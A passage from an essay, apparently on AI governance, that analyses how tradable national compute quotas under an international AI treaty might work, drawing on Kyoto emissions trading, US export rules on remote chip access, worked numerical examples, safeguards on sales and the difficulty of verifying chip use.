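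Strong demand would also change the sellers' tactics. In the earlier Kyoto example, where demand was P = 20 − 10Q and the surplus was 5 billion, competition drove the price to zero, and a single seller did best by holding back most of its allowances. Suppose demand for compute quota is P = 100 − 10Q, with the same surplus of 5. Competing sellers could sell everything at a price of 50. A single seller would also sell all 5, because its revenue, Q × (100 − 10Q), is highest at Q = 5. Sellers would therefore earn a good price without a cartel and gain nothing by holding quota back.

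These numbers are invented, and demand would depend on how tight the cap was. AI leaders would be unlikely to accept a cap that left them close to 71 units short out of 100, so under a real agreement they might initially need to buy much less. Companies can also get more from the chips they have. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find cheaper methods, and that its models performed about as well as the leading ones at a fraction of the cost. Such savings would limit what buyers would pay for quota, but might not reduce demand for long, because cheaper computing makes more uses worthwhile.

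Buyers would probably also be less embarrassed than the governments that bought AAUs, because most would be companies expecting to profit from the quota.

### Renting instead of selling

Whether a market in quotas appears depends on how the treaty counts compute. It could count chips against the country where they are located or against the home country of the company that uses them.

Suppose country A has a quota of 100 and its companies want to use 140. Country B has a quota of 50 and uses 10.

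| Compute counts against | What A's companies do | Quota sold | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country where the chips stand | Rent 40 units in B | none | 150 |
| The user's home country | Buy 40 units of quota from B | 40 | 150 |

Total compute is the same whether the treaty counts it by location or by user. If the treaty counts by location, state A's companies can use state B's spare quota by renting compute in B, and B never has to sell the quota. B's government earns taxes and perhaps income from electricity, while the data centre's owner collects the rent. If the treaty counts by user, B's government can charge for the quota itself, and the chips may never leave A.

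Unlike a sale, renting gives B a local industry and the ability to cut the power or seize the chips in an emergency. That control would worry A. The Diffusion Rule let approved American and allied companies put up to 7 per cent of their computing capacity in any one country, and the White House said this would keep frontier training at home. A government with that priority might prefer to buy quota. But quota is only permission to compute. Xie and colleagues note that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, so a company short of electricity might rent abroad even if it could buy all the quota it wanted.

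China already rents AI compute abroad on a large scale. ChinaTalk estimated that in November 2026 rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute. They made up about a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk describes these numbers as illustrative. In April, using an older model, it had put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third, so the estimate is sensitive to method.

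This business grew out of rules based mainly on location. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere. Data centres then multiplied in nearby countries. Epoch AI tracks overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk says about 94 per cent of it is in three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

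The host countries had no quotas, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence. Still, they let foreign companies use large amounts of compute on their territory and showed little sign of wanting to reserve it for their own industries. If quotas were counted by location, many states would probably host foreign companies in the same way and never openly sell any quota.

### Counting by user

The American rule of November 2026 moved towards counting compute by user. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies according to where the user or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, and adds up capacity across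 linked data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

BIS had previously taken the opposite view. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. If a treaty left the same question open, companies would have an incentive to build wherever the counting rules were most lenient.

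Counting by user is also difficult. A customer may be a front for another company, so the rule also covers indirect access, including firms that train models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or products, so officials must know what the chips are used for. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A broad reading of the exemption could exclude much of that business from the rule.

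### Rivals as buyers

Kyoto's buyers did not mind if another country bought Ukrainian allowances, but the countries leading in AI would mind a great deal if a rival bought unused compute quota. According to ChinaTalk's model, China's most advanced computing capacity will fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every 10% of its rented compute that the new rule stops. Blocking a rival's purchases of quota could have a similar effect.

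Rivalry between buyers could raise prices. Suppose a block of quota is worth 10 to each of two rivals for their own use, and each expects to lose 6 if the other gets it. Each would then pay up to 16, and the seller could earn more than the quota was worth to anyone for computing. Some buyers might leave the quota unused, having bought it only to keep it from a rival.

But the United States might be able to keep China from buying quotas. Most of the world depends on chips that are subject to American export controls, and the 2026 rule requires extra licences for shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at an American think tank, told Hindustan Times that the four Asian countries had been major hubs for compute bound for China or rented by Chinese AI labs. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could use import restrictions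 and trade blacklists against countries that tolerate evasion. A government aware of this would think carefully before selling its quota to China. If the United States were then the only buyer, it could offer very little, since the seller's alternative would be to let the quota go unused.

The second outcome seems more likely for states that rely on American technology, though China could offer loans, trade or its own chips to change their minds. The chips might not be enough, because in 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's, anywhere in the world risked violating American export rules.

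Sellers might also prefer renting because it is easier to hide. A quota sale would have to appear in an official register, as every transfer of AAUs did, and a rival could see it and object. A data centre can rent to a Chinese company through an intermediary. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and had planned to rent capacity in Malaysia.

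## What quota sales would do to a compute cap's effect and legitimacy

If states with unused compute quotas sold them, the countries that already have the most capable AI could use more compute than their own quotas allowed. This would loosen the cap, much as hot air sales loosened Kyoto's, and concentrate compute in those countries. Both effects are inferences, and any figures for them would be hypothetical.

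### A three-party example

Suppose that without a cap, leader A would use 60 units of compute a year, leader B would use 25, and all other states together would use 15. A treaty caps the world at 100 units a year. A gets a quota of 40, B gets 25, and the others get 35. The table compares this cap with one of 80, which cuts each quota by a fifth, to 32, 20 and 28.

| | A uses | B uses | Others use | Total |
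|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Cap of 100, no sales | 40 | 25 | 15 | 80 |
| Cap of 100, A buys 20 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Cap of 80, no sales | 32 | 20 | 15 | 67 |
| Cap of 80, A buys 13 | 45 | 20 | 15 | 80 |

Under the cap of 100, A has to give up a third of its compute unless it can buy more quota. The others have 20 units to spare. If A buys them all, every state uses as much compute as it would have without a treaty, and the cap does nothing except move money from A to the sellers. (A might buy slightly less than 20, because the price would put it off its least valuable computing.)

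Under the cap of 80, the others have only 13 units to spare, and A reaches 45 if it outbids B for all of them. The sale still loosens the cap by raising the total from 67 to 80, but the total can't rise any further, so A and B have to give up 20 units between them however much they trade. The level of the cap therefore matters more than whether states can sell.

Negotiators could easily set a compute cap too high. The nearest published plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues released in July 2026. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes how countries in the scenario cap their total production of robots and compute and sell companies tradable permits. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year and an American cap in 2032 equal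 to 5 billion H100 chips, roughly 250 times the number of frontier AI chips in the world today. Permits are still scarce in the scenario because demand grows so fast. If demand grew more slowly, the same cap would leave a huge surplus, as Kyoto's did.

### Why it matters who has the compute

A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whichever country emits it, but the effect of a unit of compute depends on who uses it. Suppose that, under the cap of 80, the other states build data centres and use all 28 of their units themselves. The world total is 80, the same as when they sell 13 units to A, but A has 32 units instead of 45.

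That difference matters because, according to Lawfare, a model trained on more compute is likely to be more advanced. If A uses a quarter of its compute on its largest training run, buying the 13 units raises that run from 8 units to about 11. If 150 other states shared the 28 units equally, each would have less than 0.2, and none could train a leading model alone, even by using its whole quota on one run. The sale moves compute that was too scattered to produce a leading model to a country that can produce one.

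The effect would be smaller if several companies in A shared the purchased quota, though the richest would probably buy most of it. Concentration can also make compute easier to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. But easier monitoring is a reason to put chips in a few buildings, not to concentrate quota in one state, since a monitored building in A could hold chips that other states use.

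The risk also depends on what A does with its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give two examples of how an AI company might divide its compute. In the first, the company uses 66 per cent to make its models more capable. In the second, it is deliberately slowing down and uses only 20 per cent for this, with about half of all its compute serving customers. A's companies would use about 26 of their 40 units to improve their models if they followed the first pattern and bought no quota, but only 12 of 60 if they followed the second and bought 20 units. So a limit on how companies use compute could slow A more than a ban on buying quota. Such a limit would be harder to enforce, because a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable, and Dean and Larsen concede that it's hard to draw a crisp line.

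### What a limit on each training run would add

A treaty could combine quotas with a per-run limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Under such a limit, A couldn't use purchased quota to train a model with more compute than anyone else may use. This would reassure B, whose worst fear is probably a sudden jump by A.

But A could still do many more runs of the permitted size. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 1,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so a country that bought quota for 50,000 H100s could do 50 such runs at a time. Many of these runs could test ways to train better models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training because models trained at a fixed scale keep getting more capable as methods improve. Christoph also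 warns that developers might split a large job into pieces that each stay under the limit.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the build-up of unused improvements a "software overhang". If a treaty delays large training runs but lets research continue, progress could come in a burst when governments allow the runs again. Purchased quota would enlarge the overhang, because A could do more research while it waited.

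A per-run limit also doesn't restrict how many copies A can run of a finished model. If the main worry is mass unemployment or automated cyberattacks, the number of copies may matter more than the size of the largest run.

The sellers would lose revenue too, because A would probably pay less for extra quota that it couldn't use for its most ambitious training runs.

### The case for paying poorer states

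Supporters could argue that quota sales give poorer states a reason to join. Scher and colleagues think a halt must extend to every country. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer might catch up within a couple of years. A country with no AI industry gains little from a treaty that forbids it to build one, so income from selling quota might persuade it to sign.

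The income could be modest. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion building compute clusters in 2026. If they spent another 1 per cent of that on quota, and 150 states shared it equally, each would receive about $45 million a year, which would be a lot for Tuvalu but very little for Nigeria.

The money from quota sales would also go to many countries whose membership is not urgent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, say his agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Most of the likely sellers have neither. But if these countries stayed outside the treaty, companies could build data centres there to escape it, so paying them to join has some value.

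"Paying for restraint" overstates what happens in the example, though, because the other states use 15 units whether or not they sell. A is paying them for quota they didn't need. Selling involves restraint only if the sellers would otherwise have built data centres.

Other rewards for joining would not loosen the cap. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for countries that still refuse to join. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, points out that members could make and own chips without other states acting to protect themselves. These offers might appeal more to India than cash would, because they would help it build its own AI industry.

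### Exemption, suspicion and dependence

The simplest objection is that A buys its way out of the treaty. In the example with a cap of 100, A uses all 60 units it wanted, while other governments and companies still have to submit to inspections. Defenders of hot air answered the same complaint by saying that the buyer had followed the rules. A could say the same, but that would do little to reassure people who supported the cap because they feared A's next model.

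B has a different reason to object. Without sales, A has 1.6 times as much compute as B. If A buys 20 units, it has 2.4 times as much, the same ratio as before the treaty. If B signed to narrow the gap, it has accepted inspectors without getting what it wanted. B could bid for quota itself, which would benefit the sellers but turn the treaty into another race. It could also leave. In any realistic version A and B are the United States and China, so B's departure would probably end the treaty.

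According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the American chip caps of 2025 were meant to reduce the surplus compute around the world that might eventually reach China. A government with that concern about chips would presumably have it about surplus quotas too.

Purchased quota could also leave A stronger after the treaty ended. A's right to use the extra compute might last only a year, but A would still own the chips it had bought for that purpose. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement collapsed, the chips built up in the meantime would make the new race much faster, and he would have states respond by destroying the data centres built since the deal. Kyoto's buyers got no comparable advantage from their purchases.

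Sellers of quota might lose their claim on the technology. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that states that can't develop leading models, or get the hardware to train them, will have to choose between dependency and weakness. Kokotajlo's plan is partly meant to let other companies and countries catch up, because he thinks it would be terrible if a few organisations controlled all the advanced AI. Selling unused quota to the leaders would work against that aim.

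Growiec and colleagues make a related point about people within one country. Under a permit scheme like Plan A's, the state can share the revenue among its citizens, but a small group still owns the chips. They contrast this with "universal basic capital", in which everyone owns a share of the capital. They argue that the shares must be non-transferable, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality. If this also holds for states, which is an inference, that is a reason to give poorer countries quotas they can't sell.

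But a quota gives a state little claim on AI if it has no chips. Forbidding Tuvalu to sell its quota would not get it a data centre. The objection is stronger against permanent sales, or sales by large states that could realistically use their quotas. A seller could also ask for part of the payment in computing time. If the other states sold A 20 units and received 2 back as computing time for their universities and public services, they would keep some access to the technology, though they would have to rely on A to provide it.

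*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for letting countries' bargaining power decide which training practices to ban, making the agreement a means for the well-informed use of force. Quotas could have the same problem. According to the Plan A review, dividing the caps between the United States and China will probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and there is no obvious formula for it. If the two countries settled the division between themselves and left the rest of the world a small share to sell, the sales would look more like a cheap way to buy other countries' signatures than like compensation.

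B's objection is probably the most dangerous of these to a treaty, because it could make an indispensable member leave. Unfairness to the sellers might be morally worse, but most sellers could do less about it.

### Spending the revenue on audits

Christoph proposes spending some of the revenue from his permit auctions on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, and having groups of countries recognise one another's audits. Sellers of national quota could promise to spend their income in the same way. Such promises would resemble the green investment schemes, which mostly failed to show that they had offset the associated sales.

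Offsetting would be even harder with compute. A green investment scheme could at least compare tonnes of emissions cut with allowances sold. Christoph himself writes that "compute is not harm", so no number of audits equals a unit of compute. An auditor in Kenya might help hospitals there use AI more safely but have no effect on a training run in California.

Suppose A's purchase raises its yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Audits that nobody would otherwise have paid for would have to cut the new risk by 23 per cent to bring it back to 1 per cent. That might be possible if the money paid for inspectors inside A's own companies. It is very unlikely if the inspectors work in the seller's country, unless their job is to find data centres hidden to evade the treaty.

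An audit office funded by quota sales would also have an incentive to overlook buyers' violations, because finding one might stop the sales and cut off its budget. Paying the revenue into a common fund would reduce this problem, though the sellers would then have less control over the money.

A promise by the buyer might work better than one by the seller. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that American developers should spend at least 25 per cent of their compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. Its modelling assumes that this research would still advance AI capabilities as much as devoting an extra 5 per cent of all compute to them. If a treaty applied the same rule to purchased quota, A would spend 5 of its 20 extra units on safety research, which would advance capabilities as much as 1 unit spent on them directly. A could use the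 other 15 units for anything else the treaty allowed. The rule would lower the risk from the purchase, but nobody knows whether 5 units of safety research would offset the risk from the other 15.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Negotiators could also restrict the sales. The table shows how each of six possible safeguards, applied alone, would affect the example with a cap of 100. Without sales, A uses 40 units and the world uses 80.

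| Safeguard | A uses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 |
| Other states' quotas set at 17 instead of 35 | 42 | 82 |
| Unused quota expires each year | 60 | 100 |
| Treaty cancels half of each sale | 50 | 90 |
| No buyer can hold over 110 per cent of its own quota | 44 | 84 |
| Public contracts | 60 | 100 |
| Seller keeps a reserve equal to its latest use | 60 | 100 |

Setting quotas near expected use would remove most of the surplus before anyone could sell it, but it would also remove most of the potential sellers' reason to join. Rich countries would keep their data centres, while the potential sellers would get barely enough quota for the computing they already had. When the Doha rule brought allowances close to recent emissions, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan threatened to leave Kyoto.

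Forecasting would also be difficult. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for leading AI models doubles every six months. If the other states' use grew that fast, it would reach a quota of 17 in about a month and a quota of 35 in just over seven months. Use in most of these states would surely grow more slowly, but a treaty would still need to review their quotas far more often than Kyoto's five-year period allowed.

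Making unused quota expire prevents a stockpile like the one Kyoto left behind. It doesn't limit sales during the year, and may increase them, because a state that can't save its quota has no reason to hold it back. Countries that hoped to save quota for a future industry would lose the most. A stockpile might be a minor problem anyway if the cap grew quickly. If the cap grew fourfold in a year, from 100 units to 400, as Plan A would allow, 20 unsold units carried over would add only 5 per cent to the new cap.

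Cancelling part of each sale is a compromise between a ban and a free market. Sellers would lose a smaller share of their income than the share of quota cancelled, because scarcity raises the price. In the earlier compute example, demand was P = 100 − 10Q and sellers had 5 spare units, which they could sell at 50 each to earn 250. If the treaty cancelled half, buyers would get 2.5 units at a price of 75, and sellers would earn 187.5, a quarter less. A leader might object more strongly, since it would pay a higher price for less quota.

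A limit on each buyer's holdings addresses concentration most directly. With a limit of 110 per cent, A can buy only 4 units, and B knows in advance how far ahead A could get. But the sellers would have 20 units to sell and could sell only 4, since B already has all the quota it wants. Competition among them could push the price close to zero, which would remove their reason to join. A minimum price, like the one the Pacific islands set for fishing days, would protect some of their income. The limit would also have to cover subsidiaries and rented chips, or A's companies could get round it.

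Public contracts would let B see what A was buying and let citizens see what their government had earned, which they often couldn't do under Kyoto. They wouldn't change how much compute anyone uses, but they would hurt small states that are afraid of a powerful neighbour. If China could see that a country had sold its quota to the United States, that country might prefer to rent out a data centre quietly. Publishing the volume and price but not the location of the chips would probably satisfy everyone except the buyer's rival.

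A reserve stops a state from selling quota that it will need. As under Kyoto, it still lets states sell their surplus, so the other states keep 15 units and sell 20. Last year's use is a poor guide to need when growth is fast, so a treaty might require them to keep 1.5 times that amount, or 22.5 units. They could then sell 12.5, and A would use 52.5. They would lose some income, but few governments would stay out of a treaty because of it.

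A tighter cap would be simpler than any of these rules. With a cap of 80 and unrestricted sales, A uses 45 units, only 1 more than under the strict limit on holdings, and the sellers can still sell all their spare units. Getting A to sign would be difficult, since it has to accept a real cut. A moderate limit on holdings might then be enough to keep B from leaving.

### What inspectors would have to check

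A seller has to show that it isn't using the quota it sold, and a buyer has to show that it isn't using more than its own quota plus what it bought. Lifland splits checking AI companies' compute into two tasks that would apply to states as well. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the owner says, and that there are no chips they can't see.

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could account for the visible chips. It would log each job's chip-hours, who ran it and why, and convert different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They think the basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure.

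An uncertainty of 6 per cent is large compared with the amount a small state would have to sell. On A's total of 60 units, it would be an error of 3.6 units. If 150 states shared the 20 spare units equally, each would have only 0.13 to sell. Inspectors could therefore tell whether A had bought a large part of the surplus, but not whether it had bought the last few small states' quotas or used more than it was allowed.

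The choice of unit could also create or remove quota. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as measures inspectors could use. A chip might score well on one and badly on another, so buyers would want whichever unit favoured their hardware. The treaty would also have to specify whether idle chips count. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, idle chips make up 7 per cent of a company's compute. A quota on use would not cover them, even though the company could switch them on at any time.

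Rival governments would need stronger proof than a company's auditor does. The AI Futures Project notes that states have more ways to cheat, such as tampering with hardware before it reaches the data centre, and that the United States and China would struggle to agree on auditors. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper, proposes a system that engineers could fit to existing data centres. Devices on the network would record what the chips send and receive, and each side would rerun some of the work on machines it trusts to see whether the results match. The system is still a design. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo thinks the initial hardware for checking an agreement would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the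 United States use its AI talks with China to prepare such measures.

Hidden chips are the harder problem. Kokotajlo says that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, and had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of them. These figures don't contradict Kokotajlo's, because governments can demand records that outside researchers can't see. Even so, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 200,000 chips, four times the former American cap for a whole country.

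Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If a state sold its entire quota of 50,000 chips and secretly kept 9,000 running, it would have oversold by almost a fifth, perhaps without anyone noticing. But a few hidden chips matter less for a quota than for a very low per-run limit, because a quota fails only if the hidden chips add up to a large total.

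New chips are much easier to track, since only a few companies make the most important components. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. A treaty could use this to enforce quota sales by requiring chipmakers to deliver only to buyers with enough registered quota. A state that had sold its quota would then get no new chips for as long as the sale lasted. Inspectors would still have to find the chips countries already owned. They would also need to check who was using chips over the internet, because a state that had sold its whole quota could keep computing in someone else's data centre.
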